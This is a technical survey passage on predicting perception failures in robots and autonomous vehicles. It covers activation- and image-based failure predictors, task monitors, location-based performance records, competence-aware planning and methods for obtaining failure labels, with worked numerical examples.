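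The low miss rates in the last row also come with many false alarms. By the same bound as before, LFA's recall of 97% with an area of 0.716 means a false alarm rate of at least 26%, so a robot that stopped for every alarm would stop very often. On BDD100K, the confidence scores gave about as large an area as the last layer, and a larger one with DETR, so access to a single layer's activations was not always an advantage.

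Keser and Knoll also checked whether the learned weights matter. With Faster R-CNN on KITTI, averaging the layers with equal weights reduced the area from 0.842 to 0.820 and raised the miss rate from 20% to 28%. The most heavily weighted layer was the second on KITTI and the third on BDD100K. By this measure, the best single layer to pick by hand differs between the two datasets and is not the last layer on either.

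### When the primary network changes

How much work it takes to update a failure predictor for a retrained primary network depends on what the predictor takes as input.

| Input to the predictor | Access needed at run time | Cost at run time | Work after the primary network changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | Camera only | A second image-processing model, which can run before the primary network | Collect new failures and retrain; the inputs stay the same |
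| Confidence scores | The primary network's outputs | Very low, but the predictor must wait for the outputs | Collect new failures and retrain or at least reset the threshold |
| Internal activations | The primary network's layers | Low, because the primary network has already computed the features | Collect new failures and activations and retrain; redesign the inputs if the layers differ |

Predictors based on activations are the most sensitive to updates to the network. After retraining, a channel that used to respond to wheels may respond to something different, even if the network's design is unchanged. The old predictor still produces scores, but they may no longer indicate errors. Rahman and colleagues explicitly assume that the detector's weights stay frozen, and they trained a separate monitor for each of two detectors. However, such predictors can be very small. LFA, for example,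 has 1.8 million parameters and runs in under a millisecond.

An image-only predictor can keep running after the team updates the primary network, but its scores still describe the old network's difficulties, and its inputs don't indicate that the network has changed. If the team has stored the old images with their labels, it can retrain the predictor without new images by running the new network on the old ones and marking the failures again. This works only if those images have stayed out of the new network's training set. The team will be strongly tempted to include them, because labelled images of hard cases are also what it wants for improving the primary network.

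### Monitors of whole robot policies

Many recent robot arms use a single network, called a policy, to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. There is no separate vision output to check, so engineers instead train monitors to predict whether the robot will fail at its task. SAFE, a 2025 method by Gu and colleagues, predicts failure from the policy's internal activations. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses camera images and the policy's proposed movements.

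ReAP has two parts, either of which can raise an alarm. A detector estimates the risk from the current image. A predictor estimates what the detector's internal representation of the scene would be after the proposed movements and converts that into a future risk. On a test computer with a large graphics processor, the detector took about 10 milliseconds, and the predictor added 14 milliseconds to the 67 that the policy needed.

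The labels for ReAP come only from the outcome of each attempt. Every frame of a successful attempt gets a target of 0. In a failed attempt with T frames, the frame at position t, counting from 0, gets

y = t / (T − 1).

In a failed attempt of 201 frames, the target is 0 at the start, 0.5 in the middle and 1 at the end, regardless of when the mistake happened, so nobody has to find that moment. As a result, a score of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of failure. Liu and colleagues set the alarm thresholds separately, using successful attempts held out of training.

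A task-failure label records something different from a perception-failure label. Suppose a vision system estimates a cup's position as 3 cm too far to the left when the tolerance is 1 cm. That is a perception failure, but the task succeeds if the gripper is wide enough to close around the cup. If the system locates the cup perfectly but the cup slips from the gripper, the task fails without a perception failure. The task label is closer to what the robot's owner cares about, and collecting it doesn't require a better sensor. However, it doesn't show whether the camera, the grip or the plan was at fault, and it gives only one outcome for an attempt that might contain hundreds of perception outputs, each right or wrong.

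Liu and colleagues tested ReAP on a real robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failed attempts that raised an alarm and the share of successful attempts that did not. ReAP scored 0.71 on cloth, 0.90 on plates and 0.80 on cubes, compared with 0.69, 0.89 and 0.68 for a version of SAFE. SAFE did slightly better on cloth when the score also rewarded early alarms. The alarms did not change what the robot did, so the tests did not measure how many failures a warning could have prevented.

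Some monitors use no failure labels. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) argue in *Robot-WATCHDOG* that nobody can list every way a robot might fail in an open environment. They track the objects in successful demonstrations and raise an alarm when the objects' paths or relative positions differ too much from those demonstrations, so their score is an error proxy rather than a failure predictor. On four tasks from a public benchmark, the better of their two scoring methods had an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.81, compared with 0.44 for the best existing method. They left out the benchmark's tasks with fluids and soft objects because their method needs separate, rigid objects to track.

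Learning from task failures is practical for robot arms partly because current policies fail so often. The policies in ReAP's simulated tests failed in 20% to 52% of attempts. A robot that drives around a building crashes much less often, and *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) calls it intractable to learn such failures directly from images. It splits the problem in two:

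p(failure | image) = ∫ p(failure | φ) p(φ | image) dφ,

where φ describes the perception errors that a failure predictor expects. The robot can collect many examples of perception errors without crashing, and it then needs crashes and other navigation failures only to learn which of those errors are dangerous.

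## Predicting performance from place and past experience

The failure predictors in the previous section rely on the robot's current images or planned movements. A shuttle that drives the same route every day can also use a record of how well its vision worked at each point on earlier trips. In *Learn from experience*, Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017) built such a record for a car's pedestrian detector. They assume that the same place, under similar driving conditions, leads to similar perception results. Some causes of error stay in one place. A bicycle rack on their test route always produced false detections, and images tended to be too dark inside a tunnel and too bright at its exit. Such a record can also identify difficult stretches before the drive begins, which a predictor that needs the current image cannot do.

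### From past detections to a decision

At each location, Gurău and colleagues record a 1 for every pedestrian the detector finds and a 0 for every false detection or missed pedestrian. They treat these results as independent draws with an unknown success rate θ. Before the first visit, they consider every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, which is the distribution Beta(1, 1). After k correct results out of n, the distribution becomes

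θ ~ Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k).

Updating the record therefore only requires adding to two counts. The engineers also choose a performance threshold, again written τ, but here τ is a success rate and not an error in metres. The detector counts as failing at a location if θ is at or below τ, so the probability of failing, p, is the part of the Beta distribution between 0 and τ. The robot then applies the expected-loss rule from the work on introspective classifiers. It offers to drive itself if

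p × L_offer < (1 − p) × L_deny,

where L_offer is the cost of offering autonomy when the detector is failing and L_deny is the cost of refusing when the detector is working well.

Suppose the detector was right 8 times out of 10 at a junction. The distribution is Beta(9, 3), and for τ = 0.6 the probability that the detector is failing there is about 12%. The robot refuses autonomy only if L_offer is more than about 7 times L_deny (0.88/0.12). With 80 correct out of 100, the success rate is the same but the probability of failing drops to about 0.001%. At a location without data, the probability is 60%, so the robot refuses autonomy if L_offer and L_deny are equal. A single correct detection lowers the probability to 36%, and the robot then offers autonomy, which seems hasty.

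The independence assumption makes the record's estimates more certain than they should be. The test data contained about 70,000 frames over 60 km, or more than one frame per metre, so one pedestrian would often appear in several frames. Ten detections of that person change the record as much as detections of ten people on ten different days. The record also doesn't improve when the detector correctly finds nobody on an empty street, because only detections and missed pedestrians count.

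Gurău and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which past results to use. The location-only record includes all results from within a set distance of the car's GPS position. The appearance-matched record uses a navigation system to find earlier images that share enough visual features with the current one, so its results come from similar conditions, such as night or sunshine. Because this method needs the current image, it cannot forecast performance for the whole route in advance.

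### Eight drives through Milton Keynes

The researchers drove the same urban route in Milton Keynes, England, eight times over six months. For each drive, they used the other seven to predict the results of two pedestrian detectors, an older one based on a support vector machine and a neural network called MS-CNN. They counted a frame as bad if it contained at least one false detection or missed pedestrian. The table gives their results for τ = 0.6 and equal costs. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

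| Detector and record | Good frames refused, % of all frames | Frames driven autonomously, % of all frames | Bad frames driven autonomously, % of all frames | Bad share of autonomous frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older detector, location only | 51.4 | 6.6 | 1.4 | 21% |
| Older detector, appearance-matched | 27.7 | 41.3 | 12.4 | 30% |
| MS-CNN, location only | 39.7 | 16.6 | 6.9 | 41% |
| MS-CNN, appearance-matched | 30.7 | 32.7 | 14.1 | 43% |

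These figures imply that about 43% of all frames were bad for the older detector and 51% for MS-CNN. The appearance-matched record reduced this share during autonomous driving to 30% for the older detector, but only to 43% for MS-CNN. Gurău and colleagues suggest that MS-CNN may already cope better with changes in appearance, which would leave less for the matching to improve.

They report that both records lead to considerably fewer wrong decisions than always offering or always refusing autonomy, but this does not hold at every threshold. With the older detector and τ = 0.6, the location-only record was wrong on 52.8% of frames and the appearance-matched record on 40.0%, while always offering autonomy would have been wrong on 43%. In a separate comparison that fixed the amount of autonomous driving at 50%, the appearance-matched record wrongly offered autonomy less often than the location-only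 record (15.9% against 18.4%) and wrongly refused it less often (17.3% against 19.1%).

Tripling L_offer made the robot offer autonomy less often, but not much more selectively. With the older detector and the appearance-matched record, bad frames driven autonomously fell from 12.4% to 6.2% of all frames, but autonomous driving also fell, from 41% to 24%, and 26% of autonomous frames were still bad. If each wrong offer counts three times as much as a wrong refusal, the weighted error total was slightly higher than if the robot had never offered autonomy.

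One likely reason is that the decision rule and the test define failure differently. The rule accepts a location where the detector is right 70% of the time, because 0.7 is above τ. But the test counts a frame as bad if any result in it is wrong, and if a frame there contains three independent results, all three are right only 34% of the time. A higher τ would bring the two definitions closer together but reduce autonomous driving.

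Labelling 70,000 frames by hand was impractical, so the researchers used a laser-based pedestrian detector to judge the camera's detections. They projected the laser detections into the camera image and tracked them over time to fill gaps. A camera detection counted as correct if the area it shared with a laser detection was at least half of the area the two covered together. A laser is insensitive to the shadows and glare that cause many of the camera's mistakes. The car needs the laser only while building the record.

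To check these labels, Gurău and colleagues used a dataset with 3,627 hand-labelled pedestrians. They computed the older detector's F1 score on each image twice, once with the hand labels as the truth and once with the laser detections. The F1 score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false ones and FN the number of missed pedestrians. The two sets of scores correlated strongly, but some images scored well against the hand labels and badly against the laser. This disagreement matters most for MS-CNN, which the check did not include. The researchers suspect that MS-CNN had more bad frames than the older detector because it found real pedestrians that the laser had missed. If so, the record counts those correct detections as errors.

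The decisions also changed far too often for a human driver. With MS-CNN and both the detection threshold and τ at 0.7, the car switched between offering and refusing autonomy every 1 m on average, or every 0.07 seconds at 50 km/h. Gurău and colleagues cite research showing that a driver can need up to 15 seconds to resume control, during which the car would travel about 200 m at that speed. They left smoothing these decisions to future work.

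### Maps of where a robot can find its position

The same idea applies to localisation, in which a robot estimates its position by comparing camera images with a map. In teach and repeat, a person drives the robot along a route once while it stores images and visual landmarks. The robot then repeats the route on its own by matching what it sees to those landmarks. If it moves too far to one side, for example to avoid an obstacle, it may no longer recognise enough landmarks.

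Churchill, Tong and colleagues (2015), in *Know Your Limits*, measured how far a robot could stray from a 110 m route in Oxford before localisation failed. They tested this every metre or two on straight sections, and at several points in each corner, by moving the robot sideways until it could no longer localise. They then fitted a Gaussian process, which predicts a value and its uncertainty from nearby measurements. It used the distance along the route, the sideways offset and the path curvature to predict the share of stored landmarks that the robot would match. Localisation failed within 1 m of the route beside a wall, because a small movement changed the view a lot, but it still worked several metres away in an open area.

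The researchers tested the map on six more runs with 6,329 frames. Localisation worked 95.5% of the time when the map predicted that it would, and the map predicted 99.3% of the successful localisations. Neither figure measures what share of the failures the map predicted. On a run where the robot was made to cut two corners, localisation failed on 14% of the frames for which the map had predicted success. The model assumes that the robot always points along the route, but here the robot was facing a different way in a position that the map marked as safe.

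The model is useless on any other route because distance along the route is one of its inputs. In *Off the Beaten Track*, Dequaire, Tong and colleagues replaced that input with a description of the stored image, based on which of 1,310 typical visual features it contained. On a familiar route in an Oxford park, the new model had an F1 score of 0.949, compared with 0.939 for the position-based one. It also worked on a second route in the same park, scoring 0.915, but it scored only 0.799 when the researchers swapped the training and test routes. The model was overconfident where shadows and the colour of the grass had changed since the first drive. It predicted easy localisation there because the stored images had many clear landmarks, but the robot could no longer match them.

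### Combining a predictor with experience

*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* uses a failure predictor to assess places on first sight and updates the assessment on later visits. The robot's map consists of locations joined by paths, each with an expected travel time and a probability of failure. The planner chooses the route with the lowest expected total time, including the time to recover from failures. A path the robot has not yet seen has a small preset failure probability, so the planner treats it as nearly safe.

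As the robot drives, the failure predictor and the model that has learned which perception errors are dangerous together estimate the probability of a navigation failure. If this estimate is q on visit t, the update is

l_t = log(q / (1 − q)) + l_(t−1) − l_0,

where l is the logarithm of the odds of failure on that path and l_0 is its value before any visits. When the robot actually fails, a fixed probability replaces q. The robot can therefore learn to avoid a blank wall or a reflective surface without first hitting it.

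The update treats each visit as independent evidence, so it can overreact. Suppose the preset probability is 1% and the predictor gives 30% on the first visit. The path's failure probability becomes 30%. If the predictor gives 30% again on the second visit, the probability rises to about 95%, because the formula counts the increase from 1% to 30% twice. But the same model has looked at the same wall both times, and if it was wrong the first time, it will probably be wrong again for the same reason.

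The researchers compared their planner with one that only counted past failures on each path. They tested both in environments that were not in the predictor's training data.

| Test | Tasks | Completed with predictor and updates | Completed with failure counts | Catastrophic failures avoided with predictor and updates | Catastrophic failures avoided with failure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
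| Real robot, indoor maze | 11 | 100% | 73% | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Real robot, floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Simulated city | 100 | 97% | 83% | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

The real-robot tests are small, but the direction is the same in all three because a planner that counts failures can avoid them only after they have occurred, and a catastrophic failure such as a collision ends the task. In the simulated city, the predictor correctly predicted both types of navigation failure only a little over 70% of the time. Most of its errors involved obstacles or surfaces that looked very different from those in its training data, so it can handle a new place much better when the problems there are familiar.

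The robot also needs to respond suitably to a good prediction. *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) tested robots in five scenarios and found that turning away from areas of low predicted competence usually worked, but was highly ineffective when the robot had to drive between two sets of ladders.

### New places, roadworks and retrained detectors

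A purely local record contains no information about a new place. *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models* (2026) shows this in a related task, where an agent predicts changes along its route. For a transition that never appeared in training, an agent with a position-specific memory was right about 57% of the time, no better than an agent with no memory. An agent whose memory shared what it had learned across positions was right about 90% of the time.

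A robot's behavior in a new place therefore depends on the default its designers chose. *VoxelSBFL* (2026), a method for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, divides space into small cubes and gives each one a risk score based on earlier successes and failures. A movement's score is the highest score among the known cubes on its path.

| Method | Default where there is no data |
|---|---|
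| Gurău and colleagues | All success rates are equally likely |
| Churchill and colleagues | Localisation will fail |
| *Competence-Aware Path Planning* | Failure is unlikely |
| *VoxelSBFL* | Risk of 0.5 |

*VoxelSBFL* gives a movement the neutral score of 0.5 only if every cube on its path is unknown. A movement that passes through one known, safe cube and a hundred unknown ones gets the safe cube's low score.

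Roadworks are harder to handle because the robot has a record of the place, but the place has since changed. Suppose the detector was right 90 times out of 100 at a junction before builders put up barriers that confuse it. With τ = 0.6 and equal costs, Gurău and colleagues' rule would keep offering autonomy until the detector had made about 50 mistakes in a row. Matching by appearance may help by excluding the old images, but that leaves little or no data. Engineers can also give old results less weight, which makes the estimate respond faster to changes but less certain everywhere.

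A retrained detector causes the same problem at every location at once. If the old detector was right only 2 times out of 20 beside the bicycle rack and the new one makes no mistakes there, the robot needs about 26 correct results before it offers autonomy again. A good record is more dangerous because it can hide a new weakness. As with a failure predictor, a team can avoid both problems by running the new detector on stored images from outside its training set and rebuilding the record.

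Robotaxi fleets could in principle collect enough data to keep such records current, but no operator appears to have published a fleet-wide record of perception errors by place. The public examples are restrictions imposed after incidents. In April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into floodwater in San Antonio and ended up in a creek. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis* reports that the company responded with tighter weather limits and revised maps that restrict access to flood-prone areas. These restrictions combine place and conditions, as Gurău and colleagues proposed, but they rely on knowledge of where floods occur, not on measured detector performance. The cars could detect standing water and slow down, but might then continue into it, so the fault was at least partly in the decision to proceed. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*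 (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November several of the company's cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets in another city.

CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past ramp closure signs. A long record of successful trips on those ramps would have been misleading, because the ramps were open during those trips.

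The nearest public equivalent to a fleet record is a count of crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) sorts 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 by city and software version. Dividing its crash counts by its mileage estimates gives about 2.9 crashes per million miles in Phoenix, 7.0 in San Francisco, 7.2 in Los Angeles and 10.2 in Austin. Place seems to matter a great deal, although the mileage estimates are rough and many crashes may have nothing to do with perception. With four cities and three software versions, each combination has on average only 54 crashes, far too few for a record of individual junctions. A fleet would have to record perception errors, which are much more common but require a supervisor to label them.

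## Obtaining the failure labels

Failure labels require a supervisor that the robot usually lacks during deployment, since a supervisor cheap and fast enough for every robot would replace the primary network. But a team collecting training data can use one that is expensive, slow or only available in some places.

### Human annotators

Failure labels for object detectors usually come from human annotation. Keser and Knoll, for example, use human-labelled objects and count a frame as a failure if the detector misses at least one of them. A detected box matches a labelled object if it has the same class and an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5, meaning the area the two boxes share is at least half of the total area they cover.

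This works only if the annotators marked every object. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) checked the pedestrian labels in 1,497 KITTI images. Several people searched each image for anyone not yet marked. For every box, at least 11 people then judged whether it showed a real human, and at least 11 judged what that person was doing. These images originally had 896 pedestrian labels. The check found 228 pedestrians with no label and 156 with a badly placed one. Even among boxes with at least an 80% probability of showing a pedestrian, 97 had no label in the original dataset and 109 had a badly placed one.

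Keser and Knoll's rule can record a frame as a success when the detector misses an unlabelled pedestrian. A badly placed label can make the rule record a failure even when the detection is correct, because the detection may not overlap the label enough to count as a match.

Better labels take a lot of work. Checking what each box contained took about two minutes of annotator time on top of drawing it, and Penquitt and colleagues found that low-effort checks introduced more errors than they removed. Using a detector to flag labels that might be wrong saved time, but one detector flagged only 186 of 330 label errors, and it had often missed the same pedestrians that people had.

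### A better sensor on a few robots

For their 2019 work on obstacle avoidance, Rabiee and Biswas mounted a Kinect, a depth camera that uses infrared light, next to a robot's stereo cameras. Only one robot needs the Kinect, because the others can use the trained failure predictor. At each point of the floor grid, the two obstacle checks produce one of four results:

| | Stereo vision finds free space | Stereo vision finds an obstacle |
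|---|---|---|
| Kinect finds free space | Correct | Failure: phantom obstacle |
| Kinect finds an obstacle | Failure: missed obstacle | Correct |

The software then cuts a patch of 100 × 100 pixels around that point from the left camera's image and stores it with the label. Driving 1.4 km produced about 6 million patches. A person labeling one patch per second would need almost 1,700 hours. The procedure also works for other stereo algorithms. When Rabiee and Biswas switched to a second algorithm and trained a new predictor, the predictor correctly predicted that this algorithm could detect a blank wall that the first had missed.

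Rabiee and Biswas describe their method as detecting divergence between the plans made from the two sensors, but they get the labels by comparing individual points. Suppose only the Kinect detects a chair 2 m to the side of the robot's route. Comparing points would record a failure, but comparing plans would not, because the robot would drive straight ahead in both cases. Comparing plans is more relevant to safety, but each comparison gives only one label and doesn't show which part of the image made the plans differ.

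Sunlight interferes with the Kinect's infrared camera, so the researchers could collect outdoor labels only when there was little sun. Reflections and glare made up one of the two main groups of failures their predictor found. The Kinect therefore could not provide labels in some of the conditions where failures were probably most common.

The better sensor can also be outside the robot. *When the City Teaches the Car* (2026) uses detections from roadside sensors to train the detectors of passing cars. Errors in aligning the two viewpoints affect pedestrian labels most because pedestrians are small. If a label is shifted sideways by 0.5 m, its IoU with the correct label is still 0.57 for a car 1.8 m wide, but only 0.09 for a pedestrian 0.6 m wide. A team that used such labels to record failures would count a correct detection of the pedestrian as a failure.

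### The general form of introspective perception

In their 2023 paper, Rabiee and Biswas gave a general definition that covers sensor comparisons and also allows a robot to use its own later estimates as the supervisor. Let F be the perception system, z_t its input at time t, ŷ_t its estimate and y_t the true value. The error e_t comes from a distribution φ that depends on the input:

ŷ_t = y_t + e_t, with e_t ~ φ(z_t).

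Introspective perception, written I, takes F and produces its failure predictor, called the introspection function, which maps each input to an approximation of this error distribution:

I(F)[z_t] ≈ φ(z_t).

Training adjusts the function to minimise the difference between its predicted distribution of errors and the distribution of recorded errors, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The chance of failure is the total predicted probability of errors beyond the tolerance.

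Recording errors requires a substitute for y_t, and Rabiee and Biswas propose two. The first is consistency across sensors. If a supervisor's estimate ŷ′_t is close to the truth, then

e_t ≈ ŷ_t − ŷ′_t.

The second is consistency across time. Let H be the function that converts the state of the world at an earlier time s into its state at time t, for example by accounting for the robot's movement. Let ŷ_(s|t) be the robot's revised estimate of the earlier state, made at time t with all the data it has collected since. Then

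e_t ≈ ŷ_t − H(ŷ_(s|t)).

Suppose a robot drives 1 m towards a pillar. Having seen the pillar from several positions, it estimates that the pillar was 5.0 m away at the start, so the distance should now be 4.0 m. If the latest image alone gives 4.6 m, the recorded error is 0.6 m.

The second method assumes that estimates improve as the robot collects more data. This is reasonable for errors that vary from image to image, but not for errors that stay the same. A pillar's reflection in a polished floor appears at the same position below the floor from every angle, so more images would only reinforce the error.

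### Introspective SLAM

Rabiee and Biswas tested consistency across time on visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), in which a robot builds a map from camera images while estimating its own position on it. They used ORB-SLAM, which is not a neural network. Its first stage finds distinctive points in each image, such as corners, and matches them to points in earlier images. The second calculates the camera positions and the 3D map that best fit these matches. Points on the robot's shadow cause errors because they move with the robot, while ORB-SLAM treats them as fixed.

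To label a match, the researchers calculated where the mapped 3D point should appear in the current image and measured the distance from there to the matched point. Because the camera positions for this calculation came from ORB-SLAM itself, the researchers used a statistical test to check those positions against a lidar-based SLAM system. They then interpolated the errors between points and trained a network to predict a relative error c, from 0 to 1, for every pixel.

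The resulting system, IV-SLAM, gives unreliable matches less influence on the map. A match that is r pixels off adds r² to the total that the second stage minimises if r is below a limit θ, and 2θr − θ² if it is above. The limit depends on the predicted error:

θ = θ_max (1 − c) / (1 + c).

Suppose θ_max is 2 pixels and a match is 10 pixels off. The match adds 36 to the total if c is 0, but only 4.4 if c is 0.8. The system can thus mostly ignore a match on a shadow without rejecting it completely.

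| Test data | Mean distance between tracking failures, ORB-SLAM | Same, IV-SLAM | Translation error, ORB-SLAM | Same, IV-SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own robot on a campus | 357 m | 621 m | 9.20% | 5.85% |
| Simulated city | 313 m | 450 m | 18.20% | 12.25% |
| EuRoC (public drone recordings) | one failure in total | one failure in total | 5.64% | 4.74% |
| KITTI | no failures | no failures | 0.77% | 0.77% |

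On KITTI, ORB-SLAM never lost track and its average translation error was already below 1%, so IV-SLAM had little to improve. About 70% of its gain on EuRoC came from one of the 11 recordings. IV-SLAM seems to help mostly in difficult conditions, such as the shadows and reflections on the campus. In two simulated drives with fast turns, IV-SLAM lost track more often than ORB-SLAM because it rejected unreliable points and could not find enough others.

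The campus result is based on few failures. The robot drove a little over 7 km, including the training drives. Even if all of that had been test data, there would have been only about 20 failures at 357 m between failures, and about 11 at 621 m. The lidar system that checked the training labels also provided the reference positions for the campus test, so its errors could affect both. The simulated drives had exact reference positions and showed a similar reduction in translation error, so lidar errors are unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

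### Disagreement between similar images

A vehicle can find some of its detector's mistakes without a better sensor. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) looked for cars that a detector found in one image but missed in a very similar one. They compared images across time by using tracking software to follow a detected car into later frames. If the detector found nothing at the tracked position, they marked it as a possible missed car. They also compared stereo images by shifting each detection from the right image to where it should appear in the left one, and marked any shifted detection without a match as a possible missed car.

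Some candidates result from tracking errors or from cars that only one camera can see. The researchers therefore trained a random forest to judge each candidate from features such as its position, size and overlap with other boxes. The training labels came from a computer game, where the positions of all cars are known. On KITTI, with the best of three detectors, the forest's average precision was 0.94 for comparisons across time and 0.88 for comparisons across stereo views. Accepting every candidate gave 0.87 and 0.81. The comparison across time flagged 1,335 missed cars and the stereo comparison flagged 1,509, with only 493 in common.

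These scores measure how well the method sorts candidates, but a car that the detector misses in every frame and in both cameras never becomes a candidate. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot find such cars. Adding the cars it did find raised the best detector's F1 score on KITTI from 84.0% to 87.5%. If nearly all boxes were correct both before and after, the method recovered only about a fifth of the missed cars. A failure predictor trained on these labels would treat most of the rest as successes.

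### Slow algorithms and large models

A supervisor can use the same images as the primary network and still be more accurate if it has more time. For depth, Rabiee and Biswas suggest methods that reconstruct a scene in 3D from a whole recording, which are too slow to run on a moving robot. A newer option is a foundation model, a large model trained on a broad collection of images and often text. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) surveys systems that use such models to label driving data. These labels give detailed information about what objects are, but lidar measures depth more precisely.

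*Adapt, Label, Distill* (2026) adapts a foundation model to its new surroundings with a small hand-labelled set of images, then uses the model to label a much larger set. The model's confidence is used to separate reliable labels from uncertain ones. The labels are meant for training a small detector, but a team could also run its primary network on the same images and record disagreements with the labels as failures. Outside robotics, *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) similarly uses a vision-language model to judge a smaller model's open-ended answers about images, and the developers keep the failures only if the reference answer is reliable.

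*AutoVDC* (Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well vision-language models can judge labels. A detector flags disagreements between its own boxes and the dataset's annotations, and a vision-language model then decides whether the annotation is wrong. To measure accuracy, the researchers deliberately corrupted about 30% of the annotations in a KITTI test set. For each type of error, the table shows the share of flagged errors that the models recognised.

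| Model | Shifted box | Wrong class | Missing annotation | Extra box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1% | 57% | 99% | 80% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 65% | 96% | 74% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| Llama, as released | 14% | 38% | 89% | 52% |
| Llama, trained for this task with written explanations | 90% | 97% | 95% | 100% |

Without special training, the models were much worse at judging a box's position than the two best were at judging its class. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better. Until someone tests this, a general model seems better suited to identifying a pedestrian that the primary network missed than to checking whether a box is 20 cm too far left.

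In the corrupted set, 94% of the annotations that the specially trained Llama flagged as wrong were in fact wrong. It flagged 71 of the original KITTI annotations, but people confirmed only 39 of these (55%) as errors. Precision fell because real errors are much rarer than the artificial ones. KITTI probably also contains many more errors than these 39. Penquitt and colleagues found hundreds of pedestrian annotation errors in a fifth of the dataset, although they used different criteria and Vasa and colleagues excluded heavily hidden objects.

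The artificial errors were also random. Vasa and colleagues point out that if annotators make the same mistake consistently, the detector may learn the mistake and fail to flag it. A good score on random errors therefore doesn't show how a supervisor performs on the scenes that are hardest for the primary network.

### Errors on training images

A team also has to choose which images to label. Suppose it has 20,000 annotated images, and its primary network fails on 0.5% of the images it was trained on and 5% of new ones. If the team trains the network on all 20,000 and then looks for failures in the same images, it finds about 100. A failure predictor trained on these images would underestimate the failure rate on new images by a factor of ten. If the team instead keeps 4,000 images out of training, it finds about 200 failures among them, at the right frequency, but the primary network has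 fewer images to learn from.

The network's failures on its training images would also differ in kind from its failures in new places. It may have memorised the strange lighting of the one underground car park in its training set and make no mistakes there, but fail in the next car park it enters. Many of its remaining training errors may come from wrong annotations or unusually ambiguous images, and these would be little help in predicting failures in new car parks.

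As a compromise, the team uses cross-validation. It divides the 20,000 images into five parts and trains five networks, each on four of the parts. Running each network on the part it has not seen gives about 1,000 labelled failures in total. However, these failures come from five similar networks, not from the one the robot will use.

Held-out images are not always necessary. Rabiee and Biswas trained a depth network and its failure predictor on the same simulated drives, and the predictor still caught most failures on new drives. A depth image has a label for every pixel, so even an accurate network makes many errors that the predictor can learn from. Corbière and colleagues' small digit classifier did better with training images, which suggests that having more examples can sometimes matter more than having examples similar to new images. A team that uses recordings from a working robot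 doesn't have to choose between the two, as long as it keeps those recordings out of the primary network's training set.

### Rare failures

If one frame in 10,000 is a failure, a camera that records 30 frames a second produces about 11 failures an hour. Collecting 1,000 failures takes about 93 hours and 10 million frames. If the failures come in runs of 20 similar frames, those 1,000 frames show only 50 separate events. A person who spent 10 seconds on each of the 10 million frames would need almost 28,000 hours to find the failures, so a good primary network practically requires an automatic supervisor.

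Rabiee and Biswas argue that a predictor can learn from small errors, which are much more common than catastrophic ones. ORB-SLAM often matches points on the robot's shadow, which usually does no harm because it has enough good points elsewhere. ORB-SLAM loses track when most of the points are on the shadow, and a predictor that has learned to distrust shadows can help prevent that. This approach works when large failures are made up of small ones. It is less clear what small errors a predictor could learn from when a detector misses a pedestrian completely.

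Teams can also produce failures artificially, as *FailSAE* (2026) does with corrupted and deliberately manipulated images, or give real failures more weight in training. If each failure counts w times, the predicted odds of failure are about w times too high, so engineers have to divide the odds by w before they use the output as a probability. With w = 99, an output of 50% means a failure probability of about 1%, and an output of 90% means about 8%.

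### Failures that the supervisor shares

Random mistakes by the supervisor are mostly a problem of quantity. Suppose it gives the wrong label with probability ε, whatever the scene. If the primary network fails in a certain type of scene with probability q, the share of failure labels there is

q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

If 5% of labels are wrong (ε = 5%), scenes in which the network never fails are labeled as failures 5% of the time, and scenes in which it always fails are labeled as failures 95% of the time. These errors don't change how the scenes rank by failure rate, so with enough data a predictor can still learn in which scenes the network fails more often. Engineers who know ε can also calculate the true failure rate, q.

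Such mistakes still make tests misleading. If 1,000 of 100,000 frames are failures and ε = 5%, the supervisor correctly labels 950 of the failures but also labels 4,950 of the other frames as failures, so only 16% of its failure labels are right. Tested against these labels, a perfect failure predictor would appear to miss 84% of failures.

Mistakes that the supervisor shares with the primary network are worse. Suppose glare causes 800 of the network's 1,000 failures, and glass doors, which the camera sees through, cause the other 200. The supervisor is a lidar, which copes well with glare, but its beam also passes through glass, so it labels the 200 failures at glass doors as successes. A predictor that learns these labels perfectly gives glass doors a failure probability of zero. Its miss rate is 0% when measured against the lidar's labels, but its true miss rate is 20%. In general, if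 the network fails at a rate q in a type of scene, and the supervisor shares a fraction s of those failures and makes no other mistakes, the share of failure labels there is q(1 − s). For s = 1 this is zero, however often the network fails. Collecting ten times as much data would not help, because the lidar would label all 2,000 failures at glass doors as successes.

Wrong labels harm a detector, so *Adapt, Label, Distill* treats uncertain regions separately. But discarding doubtful labels can remove many of the failures that a failure predictor should learn from. For example, if the uncertain 10% of frames contain 60% of the failures, a team that drops those frames loses most of its failure examples.

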